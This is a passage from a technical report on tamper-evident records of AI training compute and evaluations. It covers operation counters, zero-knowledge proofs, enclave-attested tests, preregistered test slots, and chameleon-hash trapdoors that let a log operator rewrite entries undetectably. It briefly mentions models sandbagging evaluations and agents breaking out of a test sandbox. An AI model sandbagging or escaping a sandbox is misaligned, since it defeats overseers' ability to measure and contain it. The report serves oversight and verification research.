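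Faulty hardware would cause mismatches even then. Chips flip a bit without reporting an error about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so a training run of ten million chip-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. A dishonest developer could blame its own changes on them, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing hardware errors from deliberate changes as an open problem.

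### A running count on every chip

Reruns check an operation count indirectly. *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes counting operations as they happen. All data entering or leaving an AI chip would pass through a small security processor. This processor would sit with the chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and keep a log for the whole computation.

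The log has one line for each chip that contributed, with a random identifier and the number of operations performed so far. When a chip sends data to another, its security processor sends the entire log first. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log, and for the others it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Separate lines prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip kept only a single total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate lines give the correct total of 3,000. Each line holds a 16-byte identifier and a 12-byte count, so a log of a million sources takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally send each other.

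A developer might try to get around the count by stopping halfway, exporting the weights, and bringing them back as if they were new training data. The security processor therefore hashes all data from outside and adds the hash to the log. An auditor must later confirm that they inspected data with that hash and found that it came from people. The rules could instead require proof that the data had existed for several months, which would make it very slow to build a large run out of smaller ones.

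New counts overwrite old ones in this log, so it is not append-only. But when data leaves the system, the hardware can sign a certificate containing the complete log, and the developer could enter each certificate in a Merkle-tree log. Anyone could then check the signatures and confirm that no chip's count had gone down during a run. However, the signatures are only as reliable as the enclosures. Petrie and Aarne think nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available, and a developer that extracted a signing key could certify any count.

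### Proving a limit without revealing the run

When a verifier reruns training in a sealed facility, the public learns only the verdict. A zero-knowledge proof, which is data that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else, would let anyone check a claim about the run themselves. A June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combines such proofs with commitments that the developer makes before and during training.

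1. Before the run, the developer publishes H(H(specification) || R(starting weights) || R(data) || H(claims)), where R is the root of a Merkle tree. The specification describes the model and the training procedure and stays secret. The claims are public and might include a limit of 10^26 operations.
2. The auditor picks random items from the committed data. The developer carries out one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
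3. At each later step, the chips compute Merkle roots of six tensors in each layer, and the developer adds these to a public hash chain. Devices on the network cables hash the traffic between machines as independent evidence.
4. The auditor signs the head of the chain and only then reveals which steps and which numbers to check.
5. The developer reruns those steps and proves that the selected numbers lie under the published roots and follow from the specified calculation.

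The auditor checks only a random sample of the numbers in a tensor. If the developer falsified 1% of them, the chance that 4,605 random checks would all miss the false ones is 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20.

Each step's proof also includes a running total of operations, which must equal the previous total plus the operations in that step and must not exceed the limit. In the running example, the developer could produce valid proofs until the total reached 10^26, but none for the rest of the run. If it entered 9 × 10^25 in its log, it would have no proof for the final weights.

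Readers could check the proofs without a secret key, and the developer could combine the proofs into a single file of about 200 kilobytes. The proposal uses STARKs, which don't need the setup step that some other zero-knowledge proofs require. That step creates a secret, and anyone who kept it could forge proofs. However, the hash chain relies on a single auditor's signature, so a dishonest auditor could help the developer present a split view. It would be safer to have a quorum of witnesses sign the chain.

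The chips would use Poseidon, because proving a Poseidon hash takes about a hundredth of the work of proving a SHA-256 hash. But Poseidon is newer and belongs to neither of the hash families that NIST approves, so the devices on the cables would use SHA-256. This would limit the damage from Poseidon collisions for data that travels between machines.

Nobody has yet demonstrated everything the proposal's title describes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a training run as large as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and that a working prototype is about three years away. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to change the weights. Nobody has done this for a full language model in the number formats that chips actually use. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement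 learning or models that use only some of their parts for each token, both of which are common in leading systems.

### Compute that never reaches the log

An append-only log can be unaltered and accurate while the developer trains another model at an unmonitored site. The zero-knowledge proofs cover only runs the developer has committed to, and Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared hardware out of their design.

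On monitored hardware, a run missing from the log would still leave evidence. An inspector using Shavit's method would find hashes that match no transcript. The developer would have to keep transcripts of its small runs too, because the inspector can't tell from a shard how large its run was. With devices on the cables, the verifier would find traffic that no declared work explains. The verifier could also add up the time and memory that the declared work needed and compare the total with the chips' capacity. If the declared work took nearly all of it, the chips could not also have done a large hidden run.

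Cankaya calculates that a verifier who checks 3,000 random records and finds no false ones can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of all the records are false, however large the data centre is. But the verifier can't learn anything from these checks about chips that produce no records.

The third run would need about 3,800 H100 chips working at full speed for a year, and more in practice. To find chips on that scale, Shavit proposes an international register that tracks each AI chip from the factory to its current owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips, so counting new chips should be feasible. Inspectors would visit random chips to confirm that the registered owner still had them. By 2023, however, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may not be able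 to locate them all. A few per cent of those chips would be enough for the third run.

A developer's own log could help with the chip count. The developer would log a commitment to the serial numbers of all its chips, and log a new commitment after each purchase or sale. If an inspector later found a chip that the developer had owned for a year, the developer would have to open last year's commitment. If it had left out that chip's serial number, it could no longer add it.

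## Records of evaluations: attested test runs and public registers

An evaluation leaves much less outside evidence than a training run. It may take a few minutes on one machine, and the log receives only the model's fingerprint and a score, which the developer could have invented. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test on hardware that signs the result.

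The test runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, which is a sealed-off part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or change its contents. In a process called remote attestation, the chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hashes with a secret key that never leaves the chip.

### How an attested test works

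The developer supplies the model and an auditor supplies the test. Neither has to show its material to the other.

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and generates a new key pair. The chip signs the image's hash together with the new public key, and the enclave publishes the result.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and confirm that the image is one they trust.
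3. The developer encrypts the model's weights so that only this enclave can read them. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the code that runs and grades the test.
4. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test in a sandbox, and hashes the model and the test.
5. The chip signs these hashes and the overall score. The enclave sends this attestation to a public log and shuts down.

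Schnabl and colleagues also let customers check that they are getting the audited model. A second enclave loads a model only if its hash matches the audited one, and the chip signs each answer. A developer therefore can't pass the test with one model and serve another to customers who verify the signatures.

Schnabl and colleagues describe the attestation as binding the score, but in the pseudocode for the audit, the chip mistakenly signs only the hashes of the model and the test. A developer could attach any score to such an attestation, so a working system must include the score in the signed data.

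### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than AI chips (GPUs). They tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit it into the enclave, while the GPU used for comparison ran it at 16 bits.

| | CPU with enclave | CPU without enclave | GPU without enclave |
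|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Using a CPU with the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using a GPU. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that is for the CPU without an enclave.

Newer hardware has removed most of this overhead. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GPU enclaves slow a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that such enclaves can now span several GPUs, with encrypted links between the chips, a capability that Schnabl and colleagues had noted was missing.

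A developer therefore has little need to compress a model for an attested test, and regulators have good reason to forbid it. Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave compress the model and attest which full model the compressed one came from. But the compressed model may be less capable, and a developer benefits from a lower score in a test for dangerous abilities.

### Trust in the chip maker

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives its signing key from them, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. A verifier can then check an attestation using only the manufacturer's public certificates. But anyone who obtains a chip's secret key can sign a score for a test that never took place, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer to protect those secrets and not to help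 the developer forge scores.

The chip must also resist attacks by its owner. Schnabl and colleagues cite enclave attacks that use malicious interrupts or make two memory addresses refer to the same place. A developer with its own data centre could take its time trying these, so it would be safer for the auditor or an independent company to host the enclave.

A rival state might not trust any chip maker in the developer's country. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers, so each verifier can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one of the enclaves could leak the weights and the test questions.

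In a pilot they reported in November 2026, Trask and colleagues ran an attested test on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The test ran inside an Nvidia H100 enclave and used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Google supplied the model, ran the cloud, and operated the services that signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators could not inspect all of the code, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system from its source to confirm its hash. The pilot shows that two organisations can agree to run a secret test on a secret model, but the setup offers much weaker protection if Google is the adversary.

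### What an evaluation entry must contain

A signed score means little unless the entry also fixes everything that produced it.

| Item to hash | What the developer could do if the entry left it out |
|---|---|
| Weights | Test one model and release another |
| Test questions and reference answers | Drop questions after seeing the results |
| Prompts, settings and scaffolding (the software that gives the model tools and repeated attempts) | Claim that a weak set-up was a strong one |
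| Grading code, including any model that acts as judge | Regrade the answers by a more convenient rule |
| Raw transcripts | Invent answers that fit the score |
| Score | Attach a different number to a genuine run |

The prototype's results show that these details can change a score by several percentage points. Its MMLU score is 51.4% if answers that the grading code couldn't read count as wrong, and 57.4% if they are left out. Schnabl and colleagues also report a score of 58.9% on the GPU, compared with a published 66.7%. They attribute this gap to prompting, because the published score came from prompts with five worked examples.

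Each item needs its own hash, so that the developer can show an inspector the grading code without revealing the questions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar record for AI systems that score grant applications. An enclave signs hashes of the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template, the input and the output. The agency publishes the approved versions in a log beforehand, so it can't redefine them after an applicant complains.

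*Attestable Audits* releases only an overall score, so nobody can regrade the answers later. The enclave could also sign the root of a Merkle tree over the transcripts and return the encrypted transcripts to the developer. An inspector could then ask for any one of 200 transcripts and check it with at most eight hashes. The log should hold only salted commitments, since transcripts may contain dangerous information or personal data that the developer must later erase.

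Hashes taken when the software loads don't show what happened afterwards. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, OPAQUE, which sells enclave software, pointed out that a documented sandbox configuration does not prove which controls stayed in force (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Transcripts of agent tests should therefore include every tool call and every change to the test environment.

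### Running many tests and logging the good ones

Even a complete and truthful entry can mislead if the developer ran the test fifty times and logged only one result. This is less of a problem for training runs, because each one is so expensive.

Suppose a model needs extra safeguards if it answers at least 90 of 200 questions about dangerous biology correctly. The developer's model has an even chance on each question, so it averages 100. Models choose their words partly at random, and the score varies from run to run. If the answers are independent, one run falls below 90 with a probability of about 6.9%. The chance that at least one of n runs does so is

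1 − (1 − 0.069)^n,

which is 76% for 20 runs and 97% for 50. At 100,000 tokens a run, 50 runs at the GPU price above would cost six dollars. A real model's answers would vary less than this between identical runs, but the developer could also vary the prompts.

Developers already select results in this way. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a study that collects eight measures and reports only the two with significant effects.

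Scientists in other fields deal with this by preregistering studies, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is useful even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because cheap reruns make it easy to keep searching for a set-up that gives the desired answer, and readers of the final paper can't see the search. Some critics think preregistration is pointless for such experiments.

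Two reporting standards for AI evaluations now cover preregistration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) gives full credit only to reports that state whether the developer preregistered, publicly or with a credible third party, which results would have changed its conclusion. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a publicly verifiable or timestamped plan existed before anyone built the evaluation.

### Numbered slots

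A verifier can use an append-only log to check preregistration. The plan reserves a numbered slot for every run, and the developer must later fill each slot or explain why it is empty.

1. The developer logs the plan. It contains hashes of the weights, prompts, scaffolding and grading code, the auditor's commitment to the questions, the rule for combining scores, and a deadline for each slot.
2. Witnesses co-sign a tree head that covers the plan.
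3. The auditor then releases the questions to the enclave, along with a random value that determines the random choices in each run.
4. The developer logs one entry per slot, with the slot number, the score and a commitment to the transcripts. If a run fails, the entry gives the reason and commits to whatever the model had produced.
5. After the deadline, a verifier checks that every slot has exactly one entry and recalculates the combined score.

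In the example, the plan might have five slots and use the average. The model would then have to get fewer than 450 of 1,000 answers right to avoid the safeguards, and the chance of that is less than one in a thousand.

The random value has to come from outside the company. If the software derived it from the tree head, a developer that knew the questions could keep changing a salt, which changes the root, until it found random choices that gave a low score.

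Fixing the number of slots in advance also makes it possible to detect a missing final result, which ordinary numbering does not. The completeness check in *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026), a format for recording what AI agents do, can't detect a missing final record either, because it uses only the record, the previous hash in the chain and the issuer's public key.

The attested protocol suits such a plan because the enclave publishes its new key before it receives any questions. An auditor could withhold the questions until that key appeared in the log next to a slot number. The log would then record every enclave that received the questions, even if the developer stopped the run.

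### What a test plan can't prevent

If the questions are public, the developer can rehearse the test on unmonitored machines, find a set-up with a low score, and then log a plan for exactly that set-up. Secret questions prevent this, and the prompts in the Gemini pilot came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. But the developer may be able to rehearse with similar questions, and it learns a little about the secret ones from each reported score.

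A company with 27 versions of a model could also register 27 plans, carry them all out, and show the regulator only the best result. Verifiers who see only salted commitments can't tell how many are plans. The log should therefore leave some fields readable, including the type of entry, the plan's number and the number of slots. The regulator could then demand the results for every version.

Explanations for empty slots are another weakness. A developer that may cancel a run after seeing the score can select results just as it could without a plan. Rules could require the developer to repeat a failed run with the same random value and could limit the number of failures per plan, but an honest developer with unreliable hardware would sometimes exceed that limit.

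Committing to a test plan doesn't make the test good. The developer can commit to weak prompts and then run exactly those. The model may also underperform on purpose, called sandbagging, and the chip will still sign the score. The auditor has to judge the plan before the run and read some of the transcripts afterwards.

### Model signing, AIBoMGen and TRACE

Software developers have built simpler records for a related problem, in which someone replaces a published model before it reaches its users. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to sign models, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) now maintains as a software library. The publisher proves its identity through an existing online account and receives a certificate for a short-lived key. It signs the model with that key, and a record of the signature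 goes into Rekor, a public Merkle-tree log. Users can then check that they have the same version as everyone else.

The publisher doesn't run Rekor, so it can't rewrite the log without the log operator's help. But a signed model may come with no evaluation, or with a false one. Voluntary signing has also been unpopular. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used an older signing option.

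*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that trains models for its users and writes the record itself. It hashes the data, settings, software environment, finished model and performance figures with SHA-256, then signs the list of hashes. This added an average of less than 0.4 seconds to each job. Users can't run their own code, because that would let them falsify the record, and the platform supports only a few simple kinds of training.

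AIBoMGen's security depends on a neutral party running the platform. A single key signs every record, and storing the records in a public log is future work. If an AI developer ran the platform on its own servers, it could sign a second record with different figures and discard the original.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for attested records of what AI agents do. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026) in August. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) contains hashes of the model's weights, the enclave's software, the policy in force and the transcript of three tool calls. It also links to a public, append-only Merkle registry, in line with the SCITT architecture.

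That sample has no field for a test set, grading code or score, so TRACE would need an extension to record evaluations. The sample also uses an elliptic-curve key, although the Technology Innovation Institute's chief executive said in the August announcement that attestations should remain trustworthy for as long as anyone has to keep them.

| | Entries are binding | The log only grows | One history for all | No secret key needed |
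|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attestable Audits* | yes, if the chip signs the score | depends on the log it uses | not covered | yes |
| Model signing | yes | yes, through Rekor | needs witnesses or comparison of tree heads | yes |
| AIBoMGen | yes | no | no | yes |
| TRACE | yes | yes, if the record is in the registry | needs witnesses or comparison of tree heads | yes |

None of the four meets the whole requirement alone. Recording the result of an attested test in a witnessed Merkle log would meet it, and recording the test plan in the same log would also limit selective reporting of results.

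### What the law requires developers to keep

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets but must keep the unredacted records for five years. They must also send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state, normally every three months.

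The law does not require those records to be tamper-evident. A developer could edit them in the fourth year, and an inspector could compare them only with the published summary. If each quarterly filing included a signed tree head, which takes up a few hundred bytes, an inspector could detect later changes to any of the underlying records.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It uses the same threshold, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. An earlier version would have done more for record-keeping. According to Mondaq, it required annual independent audits, and developers had to keep the reports for the life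 of the model plus five years. The legislature repealed that version, and the final law doesn't require third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and evaluation results and to keep the documents up to date. A company can update a document by overwriting it, whereas an append-only log would preserve both versions. For high-risk systems, the Act requires providers to keep automatic event logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most such systems, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act does not require a hash chain, a Merkle tree or any other evidence that providers have not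 altered their records.

New York may be able to require a co-signed tree head without a new law. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lets the responsible office prescribe the statement's form and required contents. The office could try to include the tree head among them, though a developer might object that the statement is mainly about who owns the company.

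## The chameleon hash of Krawczyk and Rabin, and what its trapdoor allows

A Merkle-tree log prevents its operator from secretly changing old entries because nobody, including the operator, can find two records with the same hash. A chameleon hash deliberately weakens this guarantee. It has a public key, which anyone can use to compute and check hashes, and a matching secret called the trapdoor. Finding a collision is infeasible without the trapdoor, but its holder can produce one for any record almost instantly. Some blockchain designers now use chameleon hashes to make ledgers editable, though the inventors designed them for a different purpose.

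### Signatures that convince only their recipient

An ordinary signature on a confidential contract lets the recipient prove what the signer agreed to, whether to a judge, a competitor or a journalist. In *Chameleon Hashing and Signatures*, Krawczyk and Rabin (2000) wanted a signature that a judge could rely on but that would convince no other third party. Such signatures already existed, but checking one required exchanging messages with the signer.

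Krawczyk and Rabin's solution lets the recipient forge signed documents. The signer hashes the contract with a chameleon hash whose trapdoor belongs to the recipient, then signs the hash in the usual way. The recipient can use the trapdoor to give any other text the same hash, so the signature is valid for that text too. In their example, Crooks Corp. can turn XYZ Ltd.'s promise to supply it with 30 workstations into a promise to invest 30 million dollars in it. A journalist who knows that Crooks Corp. can do this has no reason to believe either document.

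If a dispute goes to court, the judge asks the signer to accept or disown the document. To disown it, the signer must show a different document with the same hash. A signer who signed the disputed document can't do this, because the signer doesn't have the trapdoor. If the recipient forged the document, the signer can show the original, which forms a collision with the forgery that only the recipient could have made.

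The scheme works only because the signer doesn't have the trapdoor. Krawczyk and Rabin warn that a signer who can find collisions can deny its own signatures. A developer that signs its own log and keeps the trapdoor could do this. The inventors' patent, *Chameleon hashing and signatures*, makes a similar point about recipients, who can't be trusted to say what the original message was if they can open a hash as any message.

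### The formula and a worked collision

The best-known version uses a large prime p, a second prime q that divides p − 1, and a number g whose powers take exactly q different values modulo p (that is, counting only the remainder after division by p). The trapdoor is a secret number x between 1 and q − 1, and the public key is h = g^x mod p. The hash of a message m with a random number r is

CH(m, r) = g^m h^r mod p.

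The message must be a number smaller than q, because m and m + q would give the same hash. For a longer record, the operator first applies an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256 and uses the result as m. Finding x from h means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible on ordinary computers if p and q are large enough.

Because h = g^x, the hash is equal to g^(m + xr), and only the remainder of the exponent modulo q matters. Two pairs (m, r) and (m′, r′) therefore have the same hash exactly when m + xr = m′ + xr′ mod q. Someone who knows x can choose any new message m′ and solve for the random number that goes with it:

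r′ = r + (m − m′)/x mod q.

In a small example, p = 23, q = 11, g = 4 and x = 3, so h = 4^3 = 64 = 18 mod 23. The number 5 stands for the SHA-256 hash of the true third entry, which records 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and 9 stands for the hash of a false version, which records 9 × 10^25. The developer logs the true entry with r = 4.

1. The hash is 4^5 × 18^4 mod 23. The two factors are 12 and 4, their product is 48, and the remainder is 2.
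2. To switch to the false entry, the developer needs to divide by 3 modulo 11. This is the same as multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12 = 1 mod 11.
3. The new random number is r′ = 4 + (5 − 9) × 4 = −12 = 10 mod 11.
4. The hash of the false entry is 4^9 × 18^10 mod 23. The factors are 13 and 9, their product is 117, and the remainder is again 2.

With numbers of realistic size, finding r′ still takes only a little arithmetic. Each message from 0 to 10 also has exactly one r from 0 to 10 that gives a hash of 2, so no one can tell from the pairs (5, 4) and (9, 10) which was the original.

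Krawczyk and Rabin also describe a version based on factoring, in which the trapdoor is the two prime factors of a large public number.

### Two openings reveal the trapdoor

The equation for r′ also works in the other direction. Anyone who sees both pairs can solve it for x:

x = (m − m′)/(r′ − r) = (5 − 9)/(10 − 4) = 3 mod 11.

This is why outsiders can't find collisions. A practical way of finding them would also let outsiders compute discrete logarithms. But it also means that anyone can compute the trapdoor once both versions of a record are public, a problem known as key exposure.

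In a contract dispute, this helps the signer. When shown the forged pair (9, 10), the signer computes x = 3 and uses it to make a third pair, (7, 7), which also hashes to 2. It can show the judge this pair as proof of forgery and keep the real contract private. The recipient's key is then useless for every other signature it has received under that key. Ateniese and de Medeiros, in *On the Key Exposure Problem in Chameleon Hashes*, argue that this penalty undermines the whole scheme. Because the penalty discourages recipients from forging, outsiders have some reason to believe the documents that a recipient shows them.

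Suppose a regulator saved the pair (5, 4) when it inspected the third entry, and the developer later gives a journalist (9, 10) for the same entry. Together, the two pairs prove that somebody used the trapdoor, which only the developer had until then, but they don't show which version came first. Anyone who has seen both pairs can then open every other entry under that key as whatever they like, so the developer can dismiss a genuine record as someone else's forgery. *Efficient and Fine-grained Redactable Blockchain Supporting Accountability and Updating Policies* (Luo, 2022) publishes the trapdoor from the start and relies on signatures to decide which edits count.

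Chen, Zhang and Kim built the first chameleon hash designed specifically to avoid the problem in *Chameleon Hashing without Key Exposure* (2004). Ateniese and de Medeiros then found others that rely on more familiar assumptions, including the security of RSA. In their definition, every hash also takes a label, which in a log could be the entry's number. An attacker who can get collisions from the trapdoor's holder under any other labels still can't find one under a label for which the holder has never made a collision.

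This repair makes matters worse when the log's operator is the adversary. A developer that changes an entry under the original hash risks exposing its trapdoor key, whereas with a key-exposure-free hash it can be caught changing one entry and still go on editing others.

### Collision resistance against outsiders

Later definitions of security cover what outsiders can do after seeing some edits. In *Bringing Order to Chaos*, Derler, Samelin and Slamanig compare four of them, each written as a game in which a referee generates the keys and gives the attacker the public one. In three of the games, the attacker can also ask the referee for collisions, which represent edits it has observed. The attacker wins by producing a collision of its own that counts as new.

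| Collision resistance | Collisions the attacker can ask for | What makes its own collision new | What an outsider might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | none | any collision counts | recover the trapdoor from one edit |
| Enhanced | any | the attacker never asked about this hash | edit an entry again after the holder has edited it |
| Standard | any | one of the messages never came up in a request | reuse the messages from an edit under a different hash |
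| Full | any | one of the messages never came up with this hash | none of these |

The original Krawczyk–Rabin hash is only weakly collision resistant. The gap in the standard definition shows up in an RSA-based scheme where the hash of m is F(m) × r^e mod N, with F an ordinary hash function and e and N public. If an outsider sees an edit in which m with r and m′ with r′ have the same hash, they can double both random numbers. This multiplies both hashes by 2^e, so m with 2r and m′ with 2r′ also have the same hash, giving the outsider a new collision that the trapdoor's holder did not create.

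A hash that satisfies both the enhanced and the standard definitions also satisfies the full one. Li and Liu, in *Tagged Chameleon Hash from Lattices and Application to Redactable Blockchain*, explain that an editable ledger needs more than either definition alone because outsiders may see several versions of the same entry, and may also see the text they want to insert already used in another entry.

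None of these definitions protects a log from its operator. In all four games, the referee generates the keys honestly and keeps the secret one. A developer with the secret key would win every game without asking for a collision, by hashing one record, picking another, and calculating r′ as in the example. *Telling the Story of Chameleon Hash Functions* (Derfoufi, Dehez-Clementi and Deneuville, 2026), a survey of 27 years of work, likewise says these functions are meant to allow authorised changes while keeping security against outsiders.

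Camenisch, Derler and colleagues (2017), in *Chameleon-Hashes with Ephemeral Trapdoors And Applications to Invisible Sanitizable Signatures*, describe a hash that restricts the trapdoor's holder. Finding a collision requires both the long-term trapdoor and a one-off secret created by whoever computes that particular hash. If that party withholds the one-off secret, the trapdoor's holder can't change the record. A developer computes the hashes in its own log, so it would have both secrets. A regulator could compute them instead, but it would have to see every entry, and a rival state would have to trust the regulator never to help the developer edit one.

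Forward security doesn't help either. *Generic Construction of Forward-Secure Chameleon Hash Function* (Wei, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) extends it from signatures to chameleon hashes, but an operator can still keep a copy of its first key.

Cryptographers usually also want edits to be invisible, so they require the random number attached to an edited record to look the same as one attached to a fresh record, a property called indistinguishability. *Reconstructing chameleon hash* presents the first scheme to combine full collision resistance with the strongest form of this property, under which even an attacker who generated the keys can't tell edited records from fresh ones. Undetectable edits are useful for removing someone's personal data discreetly, but an inspector looking for altered compute records wants edits to be detectable.

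Derler and colleagues accept that indistinguishability can hinder some uses, and they show that full collision resistance doesn't require it. Their example is a hash with the original message attached, so anyone can see whether the current message differs. A log could keep the original record private by attaching a salted SHA-256 commitment in its place. But the commitment would then bind the developer, and the chameleon hash would add nothing to the log's security.

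### Changing the third entry without changing the log

Suppose the developer uses chameleon hashes as the commitments in its Merkle tree. The third leaf then contains c_3 = CH(H(entry_3), r_3), where H is SHA-256, and the developer keeps entry_3 and r_3 in its own files. *Redactable Blockchains* (Calandra, Bernardo and colleagues, 2025) describes how an edit works in a blockchain, and the steps in a log are much the same.

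1. The developer writes a new third entry with 9 × 10^25 operations and hashes it with SHA-256.
2. It uses the trapdoor, the old entry and r_3 to calculate a new random number r_3′ that gives the same c_3.
3. It replaces the old entry and r_3 in its own files with the new ones.

Because c_3 is the same, the leaf hash L_3, every node above it and the root R_7 are also the same. The developer's and witnesses' signatures on the tree head are still valid, and old inclusion and consistency proofs still work. The developer hasn't altered any of the published log. An inspector who asks for the third entry receives the false record with r_3′, computes the chameleon hash with the public key, and finds that the result matches the leaf.

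Here, a verifier cannot use a saved tree head to detect a rewritten entry, as they could in an ordinary log. They would need the original record and its random number, which for most entries the developer will never have shown to anyone.

*Epass* (2025), a paper on blockchain payments, states that a chameleon hash destroys a blockchain's tamper-evident property. It also suggests that if the trapdoor's holders tamper with blocks at will, others can still check whether the hashes of two blocks are equal. That check would always succeed, because the trapdoor is meant to keep the hashes equal.

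Of the four tests, the construction passes the one that is easiest to check, public verifiability. Verifying an entry requires only the public key, which is not true of the AIR Blackbox chain. If a regulator asked only whether outsiders could verify the log without a secret, the supplier could truthfully say yes. But the log fails the binding test, because the third commitment can be opened to both 1.2 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^25.

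The tests for growth and for a single history then lose most of their value. The list of hashes still only grows, but the developer can change the records behind them. The developer can also show the regulator one version of the third entry and the public another, both under the same tree head. Every witness's signature on that head is genuine, because the witnesses see only one head and have no reason to refuse it.

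The developer doesn't need to have a record when it makes the entry. Cryptographers already use chameleon hashes to speed up signing, by signing the hash of a dummy message in advance and later using the trapdoor to make the real message match that hash. In a log, a developer could enter a placeholder in January, have the witnesses sign the tree head, and replace the placeholder in December with whatever training record suits it. It could also log an evaluation plan and rewrite it after seeing the scores.

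### The same trapdoor in Swiss voting software

The Krawczyk–Rabin formula is also the formula for a Pedersen commitment, a standard tool in voting systems and zero-knowledge proofs. A Pedersen commitment is meant to bind the person who makes it, but it does so only if that person doesn't know the trapdoor x, and software that lets them learn x can still appear to work normally.

Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, found such a fault in an internet voting system that Swiss Post had bought from Scytl. To keep votes secret, a series of servers shuffled and re-encrypted them, and each server had to prove that its output contained the same votes as its input. The proofs used Pedersen commitments to several numbers at once, with a separate public parameter for each number. Each server generated its own parameters by raising a known number to random powers. Those powers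 were the trapdoor, so security depended on the servers erasing them.

Lewis and colleagues showed that a server that kept the powers could change votes and still produce a proof that passed verification. They published false proofs for others to check. In one attack, the first server swaps votes using information from voters' computers. In the other, the last server needs no such information but can only add votes for certain candidates. No change to the audit could have detected the manipulation, because the false proofs satisfied every rule the auditors applied.

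They found no sign that anyone had planted the flaw, but pointed out that a saboteur would choose a flaw that looked like an accident. Scytl's formal security proof for the system assumed that the shuffle was sound. Haines, Lewis and colleagues later described further failures in the same system in *How not to prove your election outcome*.

An AI developer that generated the parameters for its own commitments would be in the same position as the Swiss servers. It might truthfully promise that it had erased x, but it couldn't prove that it no longer knew x.

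### Other constructions with a secret behind them

RSA accumulators and KZG commitments can replace a Merkle tree when a designer wants shorter proofs. Both rely on public parameters that may have been generated from a secret.

An RSA accumulator represents each entry by a prime number and combines them all into one value. Suppose the public modulus is N = 77, the starting value is 2, and the log has two entries, represented by 13 and 17. The accumulator is 2^(13 × 17) mod 77 = 46. To prove that 13 is in the log, the operator supplies 2^17 mod 77 = 18, and a verifier checks that 18^13 mod 77 = 46. An operator that knows 77 = 7 × 11 can also forge a proof that 23 is in the log. It finds the inverse of 23 modulo (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 47, and supplies 46^47 mod 77 = 51. The verifier computes 51^23 mod 77, gets 46, and accepts. Whoever generates the modulus knows its factors from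 the start, and nobody else could find them if the modulus had 2,048 bits.

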